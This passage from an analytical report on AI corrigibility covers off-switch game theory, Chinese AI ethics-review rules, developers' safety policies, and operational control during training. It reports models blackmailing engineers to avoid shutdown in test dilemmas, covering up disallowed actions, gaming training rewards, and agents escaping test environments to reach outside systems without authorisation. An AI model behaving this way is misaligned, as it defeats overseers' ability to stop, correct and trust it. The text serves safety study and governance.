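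The other problem is that the agent behaves as if arranging a shutdown after bad news made the bad news less likely. For example, a coin toss might be worth 10 points to the agent for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so "E[N, given that nobody presses]" would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. In a laboratory, such an agent might gamble recklessly with an experiment and arrange to be shut down whenever the gamble failed.

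Even if an agent had a perfect incentive to shut down, developers would still need to define what counts as shutting down. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping instantly than by taking ten minutes to finish, so developers would have to agree on a safe way to halt each kind of task.

### The off-switch game

A different approach is to make the agent unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U. She can tell whether U is positive or negative when she sees the proposed action, although she couldn't have written down her preferences in advance.

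The robot can act without asking, which has an expected value of E[U]; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human will let it go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so the result is U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is always at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

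Suppose U, the value to the human of the robot's proposed action, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

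But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is 6/14, or about 0.43. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off.

That outcome is harmless, but only because the robot was pessimistic about its action. A more confident robot would bypass her. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes.

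| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Acts without asking |

In the last row, the robot is certain of its own judgement. Whether or not that certainty is justified, the robot has no incentive to defer to a perfect human, and it has an incentive not to defer to one who ever makes a mistake.

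A constant error rate is a crude assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They illustrated this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

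The result offers a developer only limited comfort, because an agent that learns more about its task becomes more certain and has less reason to defer. An overseer who spends one second approving each action makes many mistakes, and an agent that noticed this would have good reason to stop asking her. She may also know less than the agent does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, the agent sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even though the human is perfectly rational.

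Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) The robot has a reason to obey only if a stop command gives it information about what is valuable, and this depends on its programmers having described the possibilities correctly. Suppose they make an error and the robot believes U must be either +2 or +10, when the true value is −20. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is mistaken, so it has no reason to let her stop it, even though this is the kind of case people want a switch for. Carey argued that obedience to a stop command should depend on something much smaller than a correct description of human values, such as one module that engineers can verify.

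Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study people to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to serve a human's interests, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this.

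Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that an AI can prefer to continue but also prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is a sign of danger and because the AI cares about people's wishes. He compares this to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. This fairly describes how a well-trained agent might behave, but Carey's objection concerns agents that their developers have trained or specified badly, and a stop button exists largely to deal with those agents.

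### Learning from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked at an earlier stage, when an agent is still learning. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. Suppose fetching earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and rain interrupts half the outdoor trips, which then earn nothing. The robot averages 5 points outdoors, so it learns to stay inside. Nobody meant to teach it that, and a robot could learn in the same way to avoid the person who interrupts it.

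An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a standard learning method called Q-learning has this property. A Q-learner judges a step by the best move available afterwards, even if a person forced it to make a different one, so the robot still values going outside at 10. Another method, Sarsa, judges a step by the move that followed, so each interruption lowers the robot's estimate. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa corrects this.

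The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every option in every situation, so people can't interrupt it every time while it is still learning. The guarantee also holds only after unlimited learning. The agent has no reason to repair a broken switch, because it learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it. Developers usually train language models on the actions the models took, which is closer to Sarsa, so they can't assume that the guarantee applies. If a company trains its next model on records of halted jobs and scores those jobs as failures, the model may learn to avoid whatever led people to step in.

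### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about when agents interfere with their own shutdown button. As Thorstad presents it, the agent can leave the button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering as such. Such an agent will reliably prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

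Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people would care about tampering, at least after somebody has asked it to stop. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an agent to be averse to tampering. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes removing the agent's preferences between runs of different lengths. The agent would have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run to its end. It would prefer a good ten-step run to a bad ten-step run, but have no preference between any ten-step run and any hundred-step run.

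A POST agent's preferences are incomplete because they do not compare runs of different lengths. Adding value to the longer run therefore does not make the agent prefer it, whereas someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will prefer the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit.

Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, a POST agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose a run lasts ten steps if somebody stops the agent and a hundred if nobody does, and disabling the button takes one step. Disabling it leaves nine steps for work in a short run and ninety-nine in a long one, so the agent gets less done at either length. An ordinary agent would accept that loss because disabling the button makes the long run more likely, but a POST agent ignores the change in likelihood and leaves the button alone.

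Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents like this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They reduced an agent's reward if it repeatedly chose runs of the same length, so that it would learn to vary the length at random while still working well at each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly in small grid puzzles, where they collected coins and could press a button to change how long the game lasted.

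Thorstad thinks this training method makes agents give up too much. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the board. An agent trained by this method does so only about half the time, and otherwise collects only what it can reach in two moves. It would still choose the short game half the time if the longer one offered a thousand coins. The objection is sound, but the loss occurs only where the agent can influence how long it runs, and a developer may not want it to have that influence. The loss matters in cases such as renewing an expiring password to finish an approved job, where people would want the agent to keep itself running.

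*Corrigibility Transformation* criticises the proposal on safety grounds. Because the agent ignores how likely each length is, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain, so it may make plans for continuing after people have told it to stop. The paper's alternative method can be applied to any goal compatible with accepting correction. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it would earn if it could refuse a change to its goal without penalty. It receives that amount even if it accepts the change, so it gains nothing by refusing. However, the method depends on the agent's predictions and on training having given it the altered goal.

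*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes keeping separate scores for aims such as deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch, and ranking these above the task. Many developers instead use training methods that combine everything they want from a model, including obedience, into a single score, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a failure to obey. One theorem in the paper guarantees exact obedience for a single decision in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. Another, for agents that create further agents over a long period, puts an upper limit on the probability of any safety violation, provided that the agent has learned each score to within a known error and that its planning is almost optimal. Nobody can currently measure the learning error, or how close the planning is to optimal, for a large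 language model across all the situations it might meet, so developers can't yet calculate the limit for their own systems.

### What training achieves in present models

Language models don't contain a score that an engineer could edit in this way, so developers try to influence their dispositions with examples, written principles and rewards. This mostly works, but not completely. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven recent models obeyed every request to stop, although overall refusal rates were only 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the setting.

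The most detailed evidence on how to improve this behaviour comes from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, framing somebody for a crime, or blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

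Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had a model write the examples with extra instructions, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to disagree openly with a rule the model found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. The resulting examples included more reasoning about why an action was right or wrong, and the rate of misconduct fell to about 3%. The reasons in the examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the good behaviour itself.

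Another set of examples, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, worked just as well with far less text. The AI never has to decide anything about its own shutdown in these examples. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% using stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The improvement from such documents persisted through further training with rewards.

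Their explanation is that earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and didn't cover acting as an agent with tools. In that role, the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rebellious machines. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a different name. If the explanation is right, each new kind of work a developer gives its model could expose another gap in its safety training.

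The experiments also show that a developer can mislead itself by training on dilemmas that resemble its test. Such training reduced misconduct on the test but not in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A low misconduct score is therefore weak evidence of corrigibility if the developer trained on similar cases, and an outsider should ask whether it did.

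Even the better results cover only part of what Soares and colleagues asked for. A model that refuses to blackmail has passed a test of not manipulating people, at least in that story. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether the model would report a broken stop button or make sure that its helper agents could be stopped. They also say that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

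*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months later by a colleague for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developer wants, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some methods carried over well and others didn't, but it suggests that the successes were not typical. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which models tried to cover up disallowed actions.

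He also says it is getting harder to tell an obedient model from one that only behaves well when tested. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. For now, developers have good reason to keep the stop mechanism on machines the model cannot reach, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation.

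## How developers review and restrain their own research

Keeping the stop mechanism on separate machines takes time and money, so somebody in the company has to insist on it. Somebody also has to be able to refuse a project that nobody would know how to stop. Article 10 of the 2021 norms left this to developers' self-discipline and gave them no procedure. Chinese ministries have since written a procedure, and several large Western developers have adopted frontier safety policies, which are published rules that require safeguards or a halt when a model reaches named capabilities.

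### The Chinese ethics committee

China has two sets of rules for ethics review, one for all the sciences and one for AI. The general measures took effect in December 2023, and AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) provides them in English. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates the AI measures to 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten government departments released them on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. The general measures apply where the AI measures have no rule of their own.

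A developer must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people and give it staff, an office and a budget. The members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and some must come from other organisations, though the number isn't specified. Members serve terms of up to five years, can be reappointed, and must withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest.

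This duty may not cover every university, institute and company that develops AI, although Geopolitechs reads it that way. The relevant article refers to the general measures, which require a committee only where the research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, so a developer could argue that its work doesn't. A developer without a competent committee has to commission a service centre, a specialised review body supervised by a local authority or ministry.

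A project's leader applies to the committee with a plan, a risk assessment that includes arrangements for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan must describe the project's funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, and expected users.

A project needs review only if it may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The developer's own researchers make that first assessment, using methods the committee sets. If they see no such danger in their model, the committee may never hear of the project.

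### Six criteria and no thresholds

The committee examines six aspects of a project:

1. Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
2. Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable and guard against discrimination.
3. Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system copes with extreme situations and interference, whether users can intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
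4. Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and tries to make it explainable.
5. Accountability: whether logs record what happens at every stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
6. Privacy: whether the team protects personal data.

The third criterion comes closest to human control, but it refers to users (使用者), and a model in its third week of training has none in the ordinary sense. A committee could count the engineers who run the model as users, and would then have to ask about Mara's stop button. It could equally take the word to mean future customers and check only that they will be able to interrupt the finished product.

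None of the criteria includes a number, so one committee may approve a system that takes a day to stop while another requires it to stop within a minute, and both will have applied the rule. The criterion also doesn't mention copies of the system, which led to the downfall of Mara's company.

### Decision, appeal and the power to halt

At least five members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree, so at the smallest permitted meeting two members can block a project. The committee has 30 calendar days from the day it accepts the application, or longer in complicated cases. Two members are enough for low-risk projects and small changes to approved ones, but if either has doubts or they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting.

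Geopolitechs translates the possible decisions as approval, "approval after modification" and disapproval, but the second is a mistranslation. The Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has 修改后再审, "revise, then review again". A developer therefore has to return to the committee after making the changes, rather than starting work straight away as the English version would allow.

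An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. The measures provide no appeal against an approval, so an engineer who believes the committee has approved something dangerous can only complain to her employer or the authorities.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee must review the project again, usually within 12 months. The committee can suspend or terminate the project if necessary. This improves on Article 3(4) of the 2021 norms, which gave the right to stop an AI system to "humans" in general, because a named body now holds the power. But that power applies to projects, and the committee has to assemble before using it. It can cancel next month's training, but it can't act in time when a run goes wrong at night. The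 developer still needs somebody on duty who can stop the machines without asking the committee.

The measures also provide for emergency review, which lets a committee approve urgent research quickly during a public emergency such as an epidemic, generally within 72 hours. It does not remedy this problem. The general measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

### Expert re-examination, worked on a calendar

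For three kinds of project, approval by the developer's own committee is not enough. The ministries' list covers the development of

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

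All three were already among the seven entries on the 2023 general list. A provincial authority or a ministry convenes a panel of at least five specialists in the field, together with experts in subjects such as ethics and law. No panel member may belong to the committee whose opinion the panel is checking, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree.

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop a system that adjusts the dose of sedatives for intensive-care patients without waiting for a doctor. The system clearly falls under the third entry. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the calendar might look like this.

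| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Accepts the complete application | Company's ethics committee |
| 1 July | Gives preliminary approval on the last day allowed | Company's ethics committee |
| 5 July | Receives the request for re-examination | Provincial authority |
| 4 August | Returns the experts' opinion on the last day allowed | Provincial authority |
| 6 August | Makes the final decision (no fixed deadline) | Company's ethics committee |
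| 5 September | Enters the project in the national register, at the latest | Company |
| 6 February 2028 | Holds the first follow-up review, usually at the latest | Company's ethics committee |

If the committee had refused on 1 July, the company could have appealed until 6 July and, with good grounds, received a new decision by mid-July. Instead, the company must wait 66 days before it can begin. Listed projects then have a follow-up at least every six months, twice as often as other projects.

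A model can change a lot in six months. Suppose that in October the engineers retrain the system on data from a second hospital, and it starts to give larger doses to elderly patients. The project leader must report the change, and if the risk has changed substantially, the committee and panel must review the project again. The leader is therefore responsible for reporting a change that could delay their own project by another two months. A careful committee would state in its approval that any retraining on new patients must be reported.

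In a re-examination, the experts judge whether the committee's opinion complied with the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, taking into account, among other things, the needs of technological development. They may ask the committee and the researchers for explanations, but the measures don't require them to test the system.

### Registration and penalties

A developer must enter its committee in a national register within 30 days of setting it up, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. It must also report on both by 31 March every year. The authorities can therefore find out which listed projects exist, but they have no comparable record of other projects.

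The AI measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers to four existing laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and to other relevant rules. The general measures name the offences, including forging papers, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and skipping re-examination. Committee members can also be punished for favouritism or neglect of duty.

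The penalty for an offence therefore depends on whether another law provides a suitable one. Data law does little to penalise a project that handles its data properly but has a stop button that doesn't work. The developer is also the first to investigate violations by its staff, but a higher authority takes over when the organisation or the person who runs it is under suspicion.

### Would a general-purpose research model be on the list?

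The sedation system was an easy case because its purpose put it on the list. A company might instead train a general-purpose model to write code and run experiments for its own researchers, with no plan to release it.

*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), suggests examples for each entry: companion robots for the first, large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders for the second, and industrial robots that make their own decisions for the third. All of these are products with a particular use. A committee could stretch the third entry to cover the research model, since an agent with access to a company's servers is highly autonomous and may well endanger safety. The Chinese wording slightly supports this reading, because it ends the list of risky settings with "etc." (等). But under the general measures the committee itself decides whether a project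 is on the list, and a committee that prefers not to involve the provincial authority could reasonably argue that this one is not. The model would then probably get an ordinary review and a yearly follow-up.

If the company later offers the model to the public, the second entry fits better, but an exemption may apply. Article 26 waives re-examination where the state already requires registration, filing or approval (of a generative AI service, for example) and includes ethics in that check. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The waiver is reasonable for harms to consumers, but a check on a public service does less for control during development, because it comes after the training and internal use in which Mara's company got into trouble. The outside review is therefore weakest for the kind of system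 that was the main concern of the 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks.

### What company policies require

A frontier safety policy is based on what a model can do, whatever its purpose, so it can cover a research model that has no users. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and commits to certain safeguards if the model has it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The remaining threshold bears most directly on human control. A developer reaches it when people rely heavily on its AI systems, and those systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and can act independently and deceive well enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

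Anthropic recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems won't do so. The argument might rest on limits to the systems' access, review of the code they write, monitoring, and evidence about their abilities and tendencies. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing its systems' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them.

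OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability that require safeguards. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

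These levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) and bypassing safety mechanisms only as "research categories", because it lacked good enough threat models and tests for them. OpenAI was candid about this gap, but a model could use these abilities to prevent people from shutting it down.

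In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, and requires an internal governance body to accept a written case for safety before general release. That version also extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

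Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a model past the research-automation threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case for safety. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewriting of the policy concedes that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for this. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable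 safeguards.

### Whose reviewers are more independent?

On paper, a Chinese committee has more power than the safety staff of the American companies. It can refuse a project, and the measures give the chief executive no right to overrule it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend a delay, but AiNews reports that the company's leadership makes the final decision.

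Committee members may not be independent, since the developer sets up and pays for the committee, and most members may be the applicant's colleagues. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust partly remedies this kind of dependence, because its trustees are barred from directly holding shares in the company. But the board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive has made it. They must approve it only if it rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Requiring this extra approval is sensible, because almost any developer in a race could make that argument.

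Outsiders also have different roles in the two systems. A Chinese expert panel votes for or against a listed project, but officials convene it, and their government also wants rapid progress in AI. Anthropic's external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and need the Trust's approval. They can publish criticism but cannot stop anything. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge it. The research centre GovAI welcomes the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

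The best arrangement would combine the Chinese committee's right to refuse with Anthropic's rules on outside reviewers' interests and freedom to publish, since neither system has all three.

### How self-review goes wrong

Data on Chinese ethics committees are scarce and discouraging. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports a survey of 313 universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies from May to July 2024, about half a year after the general measures took effect. All the medical institutions had a committee, as did 87% of the universities and 78% of the research institutes. Only 17 of the 89 companies had one, and 13 of those 17 committees had fewer than the required seven members. Yet 67 companies said they had a mechanism for monitoring ethical risks, so at least 50 companies reported such a mechanism but had no committee of their own.

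The survey sampled institutions with state grants in biomedicine and population health, so its figures can't be applied to AI laboratories. Biomedical companies have had longer to get used to ethics review, which suggests that AI companies were unlikely to have been ahead of them in 2024, but the largest AI developers have far more money and staff than a typical grant holder. The survey also predates the AI measures, though Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) shows that the industry ministry still listed helping organisations set up committees among its tasks in May 2026.

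Neither the survey nor the ministry's explanation reports how often committees have refused, suspended or reopened a project, which would be the most useful figure. The legal scholar Zhao (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, considers much of the existing review a mere formality and blames vague rules on scope, standards and procedure.

One cause of such formality is that reviewers depend on the project. A colleague who will need the applicant's goodwill next year has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pressures her. An inspector can look for this in the membership list and record of decisions. If a committee has approved every application at the first attempt for years, its members probably aren't reading them critically. The survey found few members with a background in ethics, law or sociology, which leaves the judgement to people from the applicant's own field. At Anthropic, the Responsible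 Scaling Officer carries out, interprets and proposes changes to the policy, and also receives reports of violations. The company has recognised the problem, since it lets staff report to another executive instead and requires any complaint about the officer to go to a board member.

A committee whose criteria have no thresholds can record that a system is "controllable" without giving a stopping time, a test result or the level at which the system would have failed. Chinese committees may have little more than such criteria to work with. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) lists incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools among the weak points of AI ethics governance. Even a threshold is not enough if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research,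 but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI took a similar precaution, at least in cybersecurity, where it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). When a test can't give a clear answer, it is safer to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, and outsiders can check whether a developer does so.

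Comparing the date of approval with the date training began shows whether a review came late. If a committee reviews a project after training has begun, refusing it means writing off money the company has already spent. The Chinese procedure avoids this by requiring approval first, but at that point the committee has only a plan, and many of a model's abilities emerge during training. Anthropic's reports, by contrast, describe models that exist, but employees may already be using them. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. A developer needs one review before it commits the money and another before employees start to use the model.

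Finally, a committee may hold every follow-up on time yet never reconsider an approval. Under the Chinese rules, if a project has had no major changes, two members can handle its follow-up, and they rely mostly on the project leader to report any changes. An inspector should compare the follow-up papers with the developer's record of training runs. If the engineers have retrained the model several times and the committee still has only the original risk assessment, the approval no longer matches the system in use.

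Developers can also miss fixed testing deadlines. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. The explanation is plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but Anthropic itself missed the deadline, assessed the consequences and set the new interval.

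## Keeping control during training, testing and internal use

An ethics committee can't meet quickly enough to halt a run that is going wrong, so control depends on measures the developer has already put in place. These are limited permissions, separation from outside systems, records of the model's actions, alerts that reach a named person, tested stop and restore procedures, and a duty to report incidents. In 2026 several of these measures failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's richest developers.

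### Before a run starts

A developer should give an agent only the access its current task requires, and withdraw that access when the task ends. This limits the damage the agent can do whatever its aims, so it works even if training has gone wrong. An agent that repairs a billing program, for example, does not need to read personnel files or create accounts. If a developer neglects this duty, unused permissions pile up with no visible effect at first. An inspector can find them by comparing what each agent was allowed to do last month with what it did. Employees' accounts need limits too, because an agent that works through one has all the employee's access. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data.

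Isolating the test environment keeps a model's mistakes inside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and the connection was live. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. It now wants all cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, and somebody to verify this before each test.

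A failure of separation is hard to notice because the test seems to run normally, so somebody has to try to get through the barrier. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model attempt this before the real test begins, offline and under close supervision, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still hold if the settings are wrong. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

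Records let people reconstruct what a model did, provided that the model can't alter them and staff can find them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of individual runs, and found three of the four cases. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic reported no further cases of similar severity. The scale of the search is reassuring, although a Claude model was judging other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

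An alert is useful only if it reaches somebody who understands it and has the authority to act on it. Alerts that go unanswered are a sign of failure, as are alerts that everybody dismisses. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes approved faulty training environments because they mistook its monitors' warnings for false alarms. A developer should therefore record who received each alert, when, and what that person did about it, so that others can tell whether a system raised no alarms or people ignored them.

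Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. To restore the earlier state, a developer needs a saved version and has to know when the trouble began. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was earning rewards without properly doing its tasks. Engineers went back to a version saved before the model had learned this, losing three days of training, and changed the training environments before resuming. Mara's company would have lost about two weeks of training and also had to remove the bad tests from the checker. A drill can reveal such problems in advance, for instance that the restored version has the same fault.

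Finally, the developer has to report an incident to the people who can limit the harm, including outsiders whose systems the model has reached. The duty needs a deadline counted from when anyone on the staff discovers the incident, and the developer has failed in it if the victims find out first. The duty also has to cover incidents during tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US Congress would require reports only of events outside structured testing, which would leave out all the incidents described here.

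### The arithmetic of detection time

Detection time is the time between an AI system's first unauthorised action and the moment a responsible person learns of it. Suppose 100 agents each take six actions a minute, or 600 a minute together. They will take 3,000 actions if the detection time is five minutes, and about 6 million if it is a week.

Stopping the agents also takes time. If detection takes D minutes and halting them takes another S minutes, the agents perform 600 × (D + S) actions in all. A stop button that works within a minute adds at most 600 actions. If detection took a week, even a button that took an hour to work would barely change the total.

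The number of agents may also change. If it doubled each day, the agents would take 864,000 actions on the first day and a total of about 110 million by the end of the seventh.

Most of these actions would probably be harmless, such as opening a file, so the total is a better measure of how much work investigators would have than of the damage. A small number of actions can also do serious harm. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the number of agent actions recovered from that incident at about 17,600. The hundred agents in the example would take that many actions in half an hour.

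### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents outside the permitted channels | Apparently nobody |
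| Late May | Agents also get onto the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | After an outage, the security team repairs the affected system and cybersecurity tests resume | Those leading the response know of the outage, but not of the agents' messages |
| 11 July | Models get into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | Hugging Face, which can't yet tell whose model it was |
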